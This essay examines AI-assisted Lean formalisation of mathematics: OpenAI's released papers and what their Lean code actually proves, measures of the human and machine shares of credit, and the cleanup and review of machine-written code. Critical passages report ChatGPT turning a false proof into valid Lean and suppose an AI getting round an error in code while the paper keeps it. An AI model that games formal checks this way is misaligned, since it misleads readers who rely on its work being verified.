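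Bastounis and colleagues put their concerns about both passages to GPT-6 Astra itself, which described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. Checking its answers by hand took them much longer. They expect to find more mismatches and think the Euler paper very likely has substantial ones too.

They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n, there is always a solution, so no such n exists. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so code that uses this definition can still compile. The example is a useful warning for anyone reading formal definitions, but the general result is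 less relevant to the dispute, because it concerns a translator that has to handle every possible text. It doesn't show that translating one particular paper is hard, and it applies to human translators too.

OpenAI describes the repository as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which need not include the arguments, so it could fairly answer that it never promised a line-by-line check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* went further and called the code a formalisation "of the argument", the reading that Bastounis and colleagues refute. They are right in any case that the paper still needs referees, because people will learn the ideas from it and not from the Lean code.

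### 722 papers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

Published counts of the papers with Lean code differ. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own figure as 300 (42%) of the 719 papers left after the company withdrew three. Five weeks later, on Xena, Kevin Buzzard put the share at around 45% of 722, or about 325 papers. Both figures could have been right when published, because OpenAI had promised to add formalisations as it obtained them.

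However, Buzzard also writes that 290 of the theorems come with Lean code, and that for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. But 290 is only 40% of 722. The 38 may be additional to the 290, since together they make 328, or 45%. Either way, between 35% and 40% of the papers have code that states their main theorem.

Some of those statements are easy to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a much wider zero-free region than the strong prime number theorem needs. According to Leech and colleagues, the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

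Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported technical problems in a handful of the Lean statements, though these could be easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who led the Liquid Tensor Experiment and now directs the Mathlib Initiative, told the magazine that some formalisations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, but he had not confirmed this himself.

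OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers on 7 October, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one of them invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two used. Papers with code are safer as far as the theorems stated in the code are concerned, but the withdrawals add little evidence for this because all three go back to a single mistake. A paper with code can still contain errors. An AI system that could get round the sign error might have done so in Lean and left the paper as it was, much as ChatGPT did with the polynomial.

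### Paper 194

Lech's conjecture, from 1960, is about multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far a point is from being smooth. For a plane curve through the origin, the multiplicity there is the lowest degree of any term in the curve's equation. The parabola y = x² has multiplicity 1 at the origin, and y² = x³, which has a sharp point there, has multiplicity 2.

Lech's conjecture concerns flat maps from one space to another. A map is flat, roughly, if the part of the first space lying over each point of the second varies without sudden jumps. Lech conjectured that, for such a map, the multiplicity at a point of the first space is at least as large as the multiplicity at its image in the second.

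OpenAI's paper 194 is meant to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the Lean code was Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture itself, though he calls that "already an impressive achievement".

The formal statement of Corollary 5.4 is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, so anyone can run the tool and confirm that the code proves the corollary. Whatever Lech's conjecture needs beyond that corollary still depends on the written proof. Someone who saw only that a paper on the conjecture had passed could easily misread this as Lean having checked the conjecture itself.

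Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes at Princeton University, told Quanta Magazine that he could not point to a specific error in several of OpenAI's papers in his field because they were too vague to count as proofs. Lean code that proves the main theorem would be very valuable for papers like these, but code that proves only a corollary would leave most of the problem unsolved.

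### Who should say what the code covers

Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved every main theorem. His impression is that the company went ahead with the release while some formalisations were incomplete, and included what it had. OpenAI's announcement accurately mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs". According to Signal Desk, the company also said it had formalised 300 "top-line results". If that was OpenAI's own phrase, it is harder to defend, since most readers would take a top-line result to be a paper's main theorem.

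Even careful readers assumed more than OpenAI had promised. Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% came with "a complete Lean certificate proving correctness", but warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. OpenAI's earlier releases had made it reasonable to expect that Lean code attached to a paper would cover its main result. In August the company had published ten results from its Astra model, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported Lean certificates for all ten.

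Most of the responsibility is OpenAI's, even if nothing it wrote was false. Few specialists in commutative algebra can read Lean, and those who can would each have to repeat the work Buzzard did on paper 194. OpenAI can much more easily find out which numbered theorem each file proves, and could say so in one line at the top of the paper. Journalists and commentators are also responsible when they report "comes with Lean code" as "verified". Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is reasonable for the theorem but not for the whole 166-page paper.

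### The author's name

OpenAI lists itself as the only author of each of the 722 papers, as it did for the Navier–Stokes paper. On the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, calls this highly unusual. He argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off its product's creative powers.

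That may be right, but OpenAI gives no reason in its announcement, and there is a less cynical explanation. If a typical result took three hours of computing and little human attention, perhaps nobody at the company did enough on most of the papers to count as an author.

For the Navier–Stokes paper, people chose which problem to concentrate on and passed ideas between groups of AI agents. Quanta Magazine reported that "Mathematicians at OpenAI" had directed the agents and shown that solutions to the equations can blow up. In its announcement, OpenAI instead credits "an internal OpenAI system". People also worked on the August papers, according to OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that humans had prepared those manuscripts with the model.

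The Lean code for paper 194 stops at Corollary 5.4, and there is no named author to ask why. Axiom, by comparison, named 31 people and their roles when it released the classification of finite simple groups.

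## Measuring the human and machine shares

In each of the main cases, somebody had done useful work before the machine started, but the amount varied enormously.

| Case | Already in place | Definitions and plan | Guidance during the run | Lines | Time | Public history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | volunteers' code for the last stage | people wrote the blueprint; few new definitions | people revised the blueprint when Gauss failed | 25,000 | 3 weeks | code and blueprint |
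| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | blueprint and 20,000 lines | people | requests for software maintenance | 80,000, later 60,000 | 5 days | everything up to the run |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | the 8-dimensional proof | people defined packings; Gauss planned the proof from a paper | none reported | about 130,000 | 2 weeks | finished code |
| Plasma equilibrium | Mathlib | Claude Code wrote the definitions, Gemini the proof; one person directed the design | 229 prompts, about 50 hours | 10,445 | 10 days | all prompts and commits |
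| Fermat's Last Theorem | code from two human projects | Claude, following a 1995 exposition | occasional comments on priorities | 13 million | 11 days | code and selected excerpts |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1.2 million lines from another AI-assisted project | AI wrote the definitions, Axiom the plan | mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles | 43.1 million | 24 days | code |

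The times cover only the successful runs, while the line counts cover all the finished code, regardless of who wrote it or when. Dividing lines by time therefore does not give a speed. For Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, some of the lines came from failed attempts that are not counted in the 11 days.

About an hour after Math, Inc. announced the strong prime number theorem, Adam Topaz asked how much of the Lean code a language model had written, how much a person had written, and how much a person had edited after a model wrote it. Poiroux answered file by file, but three of the seven files mix volunteers' code with Gauss's repairs. Daniel Litt then asked how much of the blueprint people had written. Poiroux replied that people had written the files, although 50 minutes earlier he had said that some of the informal proofs came from a language model. Perhaps people had edited those proofs,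 which would put them in Topaz's third category, but this is unclear from Poiroux's answers.

### Three measures of one proof

Sphere packing is the best case for testing a measure, because anyone can look up the version of the code that Gauss started from. Here is the human share by lines, by definitions and by time, if everything in that version counts as human:

| Measure | Human share |
|---|---|
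| Lines, 8 dimensions, straight after the run | 25% (20,000 of 80,000) |
| Lines, 8 dimensions, after shortening | at most 33% (20,000 of 60,000) |
| Lines, both dimensions, at the peak | at most 4% (20,000 of 500,000) |
| Lines, both dimensions, as released | at most 10% (20,000 of 200,000) |
| Definitions behind the 8-dimensional statement | 100% |
| Elapsed time, 8 dimensions | over 99% (22 months against 5 days) |

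Between the peak and the release, the human share of lines rose from about 4% to 10% because Gauss shortened its own code, without anyone having to write more. Counting lines also gives more credit for long-winded code. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss often repeated itself and sometimes proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. A person who improves the code by replacing a long argument with one reference to Mathlib reduces their own share.

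The 25% is an upper limit if Gauss replaced any of the original files, and nobody has published a count of how many original lines survive. Some of those lines were also written with AI. Cameron Freer used Claude to make his contributions to the same project. According to the Sphere Packing Project, the maintainers had accepted 16 of his 36 contributions by the time they wrote their history. In January, Hariharan also used three language models to prove that periodic packings can do as well as any others.

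Ilin divides the code for both dimensions differently, attributing about 22,000 lines to people and 160,000 to Gauss, which makes the human share 12%. He describes the 22,000 lines as definitions and statements, which understates the human contribution because people had also finished many proofs, including much of the work on modular forms.

A line count leaves out deleted work. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) compared how people and machines work on a proof. They replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects, with more than 6,000 saved changes in all. At each point they gave the code to agents built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, asked each to take the next step, and compared the results with what people had done next.

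People added 10,618 items (definitions, lemmas and theorems) and removed 4,913. The agents removed between 57 and 618. People's median edit to an existing item was 20 characters, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents. The agents mostly changed items where someone had already marked a gap with `sorry`. These made up between 59% and 92% of the items they changed, compared with 19% for people. People worked more on the intermediate lemmas that connect the basic facts to the final theorem.

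The agents worked one step at a time from a vague instruction, so a system like Gauss, which has a blueprint and a goal, may behave differently. The comparison's results for people are more useful here, because if people do much of their work by deleting code and making small corrections, a count of surviving lines will miss a lot of it.

People get nearly all the credit if only the key definitions count, but someone first has to decide which ones are key. Counting every definition would give Gauss a much larger share, because its code contains 161 new ones by Codex's count, most of them basic.

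*Lean Atlas*, a tool by Yanahama and Sannai (2026), offers a less subjective test. It starts from a theorem and keeps everything outside Mathlib that can affect the statement's meaning, including definitions used inside other definitions. It drops whatever only the proof uses, because Lean's kernel checks that part. For Carleson's theorem, this cuts 1,963 items to 5.

Yanahama and Sannai did not try the tool on sphere packing, but the eight-dimensional statement is short enough to work through roughly by hand. It equates the sphere packing constant with the density of the E8 packing. A reader needs eight definitions, all written by people before Gauss started: a packing, its balls, its density within a bounded region, its overall density, the sphere packing constant, a periodic packing, the E8 lattice and the E8 packing.

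This is a good measure of who got the theorem's statement right, but a poor measure of who proved it, because Viazovska's magic function and the contours appear nowhere in the statement. It also fails completely when Mathlib already has the definitions the statement needs. For the medium form of the prime number theorem, which volunteers proved, the tool cuts 309 items to 1, the theorem itself, leaving no definitions to credit to anyone. The same happens with Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Claude's agents had to define modular curves and much else to prove it.

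**Time.** The 22 months include university terms, a long period when the repository was private, and the time students spent learning the mathematics, which was one of the project's aims. The five days exclude the time Math, Inc. spent building Gauss and don't account for how many agents were running at once. Either side can cite the comparison, as evidence that people did most of the work or that they are much slower than the machine.

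The team's estimate that it needed six more months gives a better figure: people had done 22 of 28 months' work, or 79%, when Gauss took over. But this assumes the last six months would have been typical, though they included some of the hardest gaps. The team also based its estimate on existing tools, which by then included AI.

### What each side could have done alone

Another approach is to ask what would have happened without one of the contributors. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint reward, does this systematically. Each contributor's share is the difference they make when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

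Suppose that finishing the eight-dimensional proof by a chosen date is worth 1 and not finishing is worth 0. Write v for the value a group could have achieved. With two contributors there are only two orders, so

people's share = ½ · v(people) + ½ · (v(both) − v(AI))

and the AI gets the rest. The table is only an illustration, because nobody knows what Gauss could have done without the team's work:

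| Date | Could people finish alone? | Could the AI finish alone? | People's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | no | no | ½ | ½ |
| End of January 2026 | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| End of August 2026 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| End of August 2026 | yes | yes | ½ | ½ |

In the first row, whoever joins second completes the proof and gets the credit, and each side joins second in one of the two orders. In the second row, the AI finishes whether or not people join, so people add nothing. The choice of date matters just as much. The team estimated that it would have finished on its own around the end of July. If the date is the end of August, the team gets all the credit unless the AI could also have finished alone.

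The result also depends on whether a team counts as one contributor or several, which the mathematics does not determine. Math, Inc. credits six people with the human blueprint and code. If all six and Gauss were indispensable, each would get 1/7, so the people together would get 6/7 rather than the ½ they would get as a single contributor.

The second row shows why better models seem to erase earlier human credit. If the AI had a probability p of finishing alone by the end of January, people's expected share would be (1 − p)/2. Nobody knows p for the Gauss of January 2026. For the best systems at the end of 2026 it is probably close to 1, since Claude's agents have formalised a much longer proof and written most of the definitions themselves. Repeating the calculation with a newer model therefore reduces the team's share almost to zero, although the January proof has not changed.

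This is reasonable for planning. A mathematician deciding whether to spend two years writing definitions and a blueprint for a similar theorem should ask what current systems can do without them. If the only aim is a finished proof, writing them is much less useful now than it was in 2024.

The human share of past work should be judged against the AI that existed at the time rather than today's AI. Even if a system could now formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture in a week, Hales's team, who finished in 2014, would deserve no less credit. If later systems could reduce the credit for earlier work, everyone's credit would eventually disappear.

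"Alone" is also misleading, because any system would still need Viazovska's proof and Mathlib. Suppose we count the people behind those as a third contributor, and the AI could have finished using their work but without the formalisation team. Under the Shapley value, they and the AI each get half the credit and the team gets none. A stronger model can make one group of people unnecessary while still relying on the work of others.

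More seriously, the Shapley value doesn't account for what people actually did. Claude's agents could probably have replaced the human code for the small exponents in Fermat's Last Theorem, so its authors would get little or no credit. Yet the proof appears to use their code, so it makes sense to credit them for it.

### Tests with and without help

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI tools helped people formalise short proofs. Between May and August 2025, seven people worked on six problems, which ranged from solving 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) to a result in topology. Each problem came with a written proof. Three participants described themselves as beginners in Lean and four as advanced or expert.

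Each participant worked on three problems in a week without AI and three in a week when they could use any AI tools. The researchers chose at random which week came first. They counted an answer as correct only if both the formal statement and the proof were right.

Access to AI raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on the time spent per problem. People with AI took an estimated average of about 7 minutes longer, but the interval ran from 44 minutes less to 57 minutes more. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without AI.

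This is decent evidence that the tools of mid-2025 helped, but 42 attempts by seven people are too few to measure precisely how much. One grader marked each problem, and Collins and colleagues accept that the marking was partly subjective. The participants also worked before coding agents such as Claude Code became popular, so the figures are a poor guide to what a mathematician can do with AI now.

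More than 80 hours of participants' screen recordings show that finished code can reveal little about how it was written. One participant, who used nine AI tools over the study, had a model generate the whole proof for the congruence problem, began deleting it 30 seconds later, and wrote a much simpler one mostly unaided. Counting lines would give the AI almost no credit, which may be fair, but the rejected attempts may have helped the participant see what to write. Another participant spent an hour on the same problem pasting error messages into ChatGPT and Claude. That answer was correct, but it took about three times as long as average and was this participant's only success.

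Collins and colleagues compared people with and without AI, but did not test the AI without people. The sphere packing team had planned a test closer to that for December 2025. With Lorenzo Luccioli and Pietro Monticone, who were organising a Lean conference in Bologna, they chose three tasks from the project: one on modular forms, one on constructing the magic function and one on the final inequalities. Each AI agent would get the written statements and proofs, the project's repository, Mathlib and a fixed time limit.

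The organisers of the challenge wanted to run the agents themselves, so every company had to give them direct access to its model. Only one company was both interested and able to take part. The others they approached said they could not give access, so the organisers postponed the challenge until more could join.

Their terms would have ruled out most of the doubts about Gauss's later run, because the organisers would have seen any failed attempts and known that nobody had supplied a hint. The test would still have measured only what an agent could do when given the human definitions. Repeating it without the repository would have shown how much those definitions helped, a comparison the Shapley calculation lacks. The same three tasks would make a weaker test now, because Gauss's solutions are public and a newer model may have seen them.

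### What a project would have to record

Checking the human and machine shares requires a saved version of the code and blueprint from the point where the machine started, with a note of which parts AI had already written. The sphere packing project comes close to providing this. Its website, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*, links to the repository, blueprint, public chat and task dashboard, so outsiders can follow the work up to the version that Gauss received.

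A project should save human and machine edits separately during the run, as Eric Wieser suggested for sphere packing. Tau Ceti, the library behind the statement of the classification, goes further by keeping its human-controlled roadmaps and review instructions in different repositories from its AI-written code. It also archives its AI code reviews.

A project also needs to keep a timestamped record of everything people told the agents, along with changes to the plan and failed attempts. Ilin assembled most of this for his plasma project, and newer software can collect it automatically. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every message, edit and Lean check, and marks each change to the code as the mathematician's or the agent's.

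They tried it on an identity about partitions, the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers. If each number in the sum becomes a row of dots, with the longest row at the top, there is a largest square that fits in the top left corner. Sorting partitions by the side s of that square gives

Σ p(n)Xⁿ = Σ X^(s²) / ((1 − X)²(1 − X²)² ⋯ (1 − Xˢ)²)

where p(n) is the number of partitions of n, and the sums run over n and s from 0 upwards.

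A mathematician outlined the proof in a few chat messages, and the agent wrote the Lean code. The log contains 28 human messages. Most approved a definition or approach the agent had proposed. Only one made a substantive correction, after a sub-agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the lemma it was assigned. Counting messages would give that correction the same weight as an approval, so a reader has to look at their content.

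Even a complete log records who typed something, not who thought of it. If a mathematician explains a definition and the agent writes it in Lean, the log lists the edit under the agent. To find out whose idea it was, someone has to compare the edits with the conversation, and even that may not be enough if the mathematician and the agent developed the idea together.

Reading leaves even less of a record than thinking does. Patel and colleagues partly address this in a version of their tool for papers, where only a person can mark a result as "audited". The mark applies to an exact version of the statement and the code behind it, and disappears if either changes. It shows that somebody took responsibility for the check, but not how carefully they did it.

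Finally, a project should publish how much time people spent and how much computing it used, including on failed runs. Ilin estimated his hours and gave his token counts. Anthropic reported the output tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem but not how much computing the earlier attempts used, and Math, Inc. published neither hours nor computing for sphere packing. Someone who had the starting version, the model and the computing budget could repeat a run without the human-written definitions or the blueprint and see whether the machine still finished.

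## After the proof compiles: cleaning, review and reuse

Gauss took five days to complete the eight-dimensional sphere packing proof, which Math, Inc. and the human team announced in February 2026. Lean's kernel had verified the proof, but people still had to make the code readable and general enough for others to use. By October the human team had decided that Gauss's code wasn't worth cleaning, and in late November they were still working on the formalisation.

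### What was wrong with the code

Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss wrote many small definitions that a human formaliser would have put straight into the proofs. Few came with supporting lemmas. When people add a definition to a library, they normally prove some basic facts about it, so that later proofs can cite those facts and ignore how the definition is written. Programmers call these facts an API. Without one, every proof about the definition has to unfold it, replacing the name with what it stands for, and the proof may break if anyone rewrites the definition. In Hariharan's discussion thread, Kevin Buzzard said that definitions like these in some sense make life worse, though they may help to organise the code.

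Gauss also repeated arguments where a person would often have proved a single lemma and cited it. Some of its proofs are hundreds of lines long, which makes them slow to compile and hard to maintain. It sometimes proved things that Mathlib already had. For instance, it worked out the Fourier transforms of Gaussian functions with particular variances, which are special cases of a Mathlib theorem. None of this casts doubt on the result, but it makes the code harder to update for a new version of Lean and parts of it harder to reuse.

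### The width of a cusp

Chris Birkbeck looked through the list of 161 new definitions and found one for which Gauss had proved some basic lemmas. It concerns the width of the cusp at infinity, which is the shortest shift in a modular form's symmetry group. A form with the full set of symmetries satisfies f(z + 1) = f(z), so the width is 1. With fewer symmetries, the form may repeat only after a longer shift. For example, the fourth powers of the theta functions in Viazovska's construction repeat only after a shift of 2, so the width is 2.

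Slightly tidied, Gauss's definition is:

```
noncomputable def cuspWidth : ℝ := (G Γ).strictWidthInfty
```

Here Γ is a group of 2 × 2 integer matrices with determinant 1, and `G Γ` is the same group regarded as real matrices. The last part, `strictWidthInfty`, is Mathlib's definition of the width. So Gauss had given a second name to something Mathlib already had, and the new name covered only a special kind of group.

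Three lemmas follow: the width is positive if Γ has finite index, Γ contains the shift by that width, and the full group of integer matrices contains that shift too. Gauss proved the first two by unfolding the new name and citing Mathlib's lemma about the old one. For the third, Gauss also had to show that Γ lies inside the full group.

The duplicate definition does no harm until someone uses it to prove further results. Mathlib's definition works for any group of invertible real matrices. Number theorists often enlarge a group by adding the symmetry z ↦ −1/(2z), whose matrix has determinant 2, and Mathlib's width still makes sense for the larger group. A lemma about `cuspWidth` would not apply there, so somebody would have to prove it again. Birkbeck thought that Gauss's version was one you might find in a book, but that AI systems still had difficulty working more generally than their immediate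 goal required.

`cuspWidth` would be easy to delete, but only someone who knows what Mathlib contains would notice that it should go. A reviewer would have to make the same kind of judgement about each of the other 160 definitions.

### Starting again

Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than shortening it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. They don't say how long the shortening took, so readers can't compare it with the original run, which took five days. When they wrote their paper, they were still cleaning Gauss's code to meet Mathlib's standards.

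*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team later found that cleaning the code was more trouble than it was worth, and that it was better to throw the code away and redo the work properly, "still with ample help from AI". None of the post's seven authors belongs to the team, although Jeremy Avigad supervises Hariharan. In its March announcement, Math, Inc. (2026) had promised to keep working with the maintainers so that Gauss's code "remains usable and maintainable for posterity".

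Gauss's proof will therefore probably never be merged as a whole. The 60,000-line version is archived as a submission to the project. Mathlib now includes some of the human work, including the Eisenstein series E₂. The project released a new version of its code on 25 November.

Avigad and colleagues conclude that, apart from demonstrating the technology, Math, Inc.'s effort "contributed nothing to mathematics". This is too strong. Even if the people rewriting the proof keep none of the code, they know that the blueprint leads to a complete proof, and they have one working argument for the contour that had held them up for months.

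### What the formalisation was for

In his essay on mathematicians in the age of AI, Avigad argues that the correctness of Viazovska's theorem "was never in doubt". He says the team formalising it wanted to understand her results better and to build libraries for future work. If he is right, the kernel's acceptance of the proof gave the team little that they lacked.

Seewoo Lee, one of the team's leaders, gives a broader list of reasons to formalise in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026). It includes correctness, but also the chance to generalise a theorem with little extra work. His example is the formal proof of Marton's conjecture. The original bound was 2K¹², where K measures how much a set grows when it is added to itself. A mathematician named Liao later changed one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 and reduced the exponent to 11. In Lean, someone can make a change like that,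 recompile, and see which steps fail. This is much harder if the code repeats the same argument in a dozen places, because each copy may need its own repair.

The title of Hariharan's August talk separates three activities: verification, formalisation and canonisation. The sphere packing theorem is already verified, in the sense that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the right statement. Formalising, as the project team uses the word, includes expressing the mathematics well in Lean, and their stated aim was a proof that is "readable, maintainable, and reusable". Canonising most naturally means going further and producing the version that everyone else builds on, as Lean users all build on Mathlib's definition of a group. The talk's last section is called "Towards Autocanonisation", so Hariharan apparently doesn't see this as a job only for people.

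A proof that Lean has verified may also differ from the written proof it is meant to formalise. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, argue that a formal proof corresponds to a written one only if it represents the theorem adequately and tracks the steps of the written argument.

They illustrate tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. The proof multiplies together all the numbers up to a supposed largest prime N, adds 1, and wrongly concludes that the result is prime. For N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11². The theorem is easy to prove in Lean, but not by this argument. The example raises the same problem as the false polynomial proof that ChatGPT turned into valid Lean.

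An early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, in Isabelle followed the written proof. However, no number satisfied the code's definition of "prime", so the formal theorem did not apply to any numbers.

For sphere packing, people had handled representation before Gauss started. Tracking is harder to check. DeDeo and Duede count 17 numbered results in the written proof of Marton's conjecture and at least 910 declarations in the Lean version, which people had organised for readers. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how Gauss's much longer code corresponds to the intended proof. David Renshaw suggested in the discussion thread that the team could write a commentary on the code, as chess experts had for games played by DeepMind's program AlphaZero.

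### Mathlib's rules and its queue

*How to contribute to mathlib*, the Lean community's guide, allows contributors to use AI if they disclose which tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and vouch for all of it. It says that contributors who can't do this are "expecting others to do the real work", and that their submissions may do more harm than good. It also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that meeting them requires writing Lean by hand. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that assessment may be out of date.

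These rules cover code, and the guide has none about reviews written by AI. But a maintainer must still approve every submission after it passes automatic tests and joins a public review queue. According to the guide, submissions get a first review within a few weeks, or sooner for small changes. In Tau Ceti, by contrast, AI systems do the reviewing under human instructions.

Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalising a well-known theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations with collaborators in roughly 48 hours. At 200 lines per submission, the upper end of what Rothgang recommends, the 414,000 lines of code would need 2,070 submissions. That would more than double the queue of September 2025, when just under 2,000 submissions were open and AI systems could not yet produce whole proofs at this scale.

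Most such code will never be added to Mathlib, and its authors may not want it to be. Liehr and colleagues write that their guide is for mathematicians who want to verify results they care about, rather than those who want to write polished Lean code for Mathlib. The Lean community's guide warns against treating all of mathematics as within Mathlib's scope, and suggests that projects in a hurry set up their own repositories and import Mathlib.

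### The case for rough code

Hales, unlike Avigad, cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. On that view, a formal proof nobody enjoys reading can still be very valuable. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups exposed a serious gap in a published argument, and the agents did not need elegant code to find it. Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean played a key role in establishing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Their claim that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it is therefore most convincing for theorems that everyone already believes.

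People can also build on rough code. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) appeared in November, 25 days after Axiom's announcement. It describes connecting a repository on the classification, presumably Axiom's, to another on vertex operator algebras, the algebraic structures behind Moonshine. The conjecture, which Richard Borcherds proved in 1992, links the Monster to modular functions.

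Guu worries more about rough code than its advocates do. The project repeatedly ran into two problems that the kernel does not solve: checking that formal statements mean what mathematicians expect, and making sure they keep that meaning as the repositories change. When people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, they build up what Guu calls "semantic debt". The code can still compile while its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

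Reuse can reduce some of that debt, because a Moonshine theorem about the wrong group would be false, so nobody could prove it. But this tests only the definitions that the new theorem uses, and the new theorem may bring unchecked definitions of its own. For now, Guu seems right to conclude that a community still has to rely on the judgement of its maintainers and experts.

AI can do much of the cleaning too. Gauss cut Math, Inc.'s sphere packing code from 500,000 lines to about 200,000, and the human team is using AI for its rewrite. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman proposes scoring code on its length, style violations, compile time and the sum of the squares of its proof lengths, and accepting only changes that improve the score. Splitting one proof of 3,000 words or symbols into ten of 300 would cut that sum from 9 million to 900,000. Deleting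 `cuspWidth` should also improve the score. But a more general theorem might need longer code and score worse, so the measure would not catch theorems that are too specific, which Birkbeck thought was the fault AI found hardest to avoid.

A library for machines might not need to be tidy. Birkbeck joked that an AI may not mind unfolding definitions all the time. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a library called "merely-true", which would accept any code from an approved contributor if it compiled without `sorry` or added axioms. No person would review the code. At each new version of Lean, the managers would delete any files that no longer compiled and hope that AI agents would repair and restore them.

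Morrison and Commelin also signed the October post, which says that a lousy formalisation is worse than none. The two positions are compatible if everyone treats merely-true as a store of raw material, though people would surely be tempted to cite it as a library.

There is also some evidence that machines need good libraries. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested AI models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians had written and checked the formal statements, and the models received the written proofs. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. A library that already contained them should therefore help machines as well as people. The test does not show that the library must follow human style.

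### Ten billion lines

Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. wants to formalise all known mathematics. According to *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026), his proposed Mathematics Autoformalization Project would bring together universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments. He compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. His company makes one of the systems that could write this code, so it stands to gain from the project.

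Asher, who supports the proposal, thinks it should lead to a single public library, independent of any company, that defines each concept once, proves each result once, and links every formal statement to the written result it represents. His best argument is that a shared library would save projects from repeating the same background work. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. A Lean version that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines. The complete version took 1.2 million, so about 97% of it was background that other projects could share.

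Compute time would be a problem at that size. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine. At that rate, 10 billion lines would take the same machine almost six months.

Avigad and colleagues are sympathetic to formalising everything. In *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, a review of their post, Alonso (2026) reports that they think most of mathematics could be formalised within three years. They disagree with the calls for speed because they want public review and strict standards from the start, and think leaving bad code to fix later is counterproductive. They also want a non-profit platform controlled by mathematicians. Asher's own requirements support their position on standards. A library that defines each concept once could not include `cuspWidth`, so someone would have to reject or rewrite much of the code like Gauss's.

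AI-assisted formalisation has probably come closest to a reusable library with Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released on 4 November. It covers a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines, and permanent tags link the Lean declarations to the text. Axiom calls it the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. The tags are an advantage over the Fermat code, but after one month it is too early to tell how well other people can reuse the library.

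### Credit for cleaning and reviewing

An announcement usually gives the theorem, the number of lines of code and the number of days the work took. Cleaning reduces the number of lines and adds days. Reviewing may leave the code unchanged, so a mathematician who reads 161 definitions and finds nothing wrong has done useful work that doesn't show in the finished repository.

Reviewers should get credit by name for the definitions and statements they have checked. The kernel can't do this checking, and Guu's experience suggests that later projects depend on it. Mathlib's public review process shows who commented on and approved each submission, so a project run the same way would have a record of whom to credit. Listing what each person checked would also discourage token reviews, since readers would know whom to ask if a definition turned out to be wrong.

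Whether such credit helps anyone's career is up to mathematicians. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, points out in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians award jobs and grants largely on lists of publications, and so undervalue time spent on understanding. He wants them to accept formalisation as a full mathematical discipline, and co-founded a journal for it, the Annals of Formalized Mathematics. He is defending formalisation by hand, which he says has very little to do with AI. But much of his case is that formalisers have to think about the right level of generality and notice repeated arguments, and people who rewrite machine-written code have to do the same.

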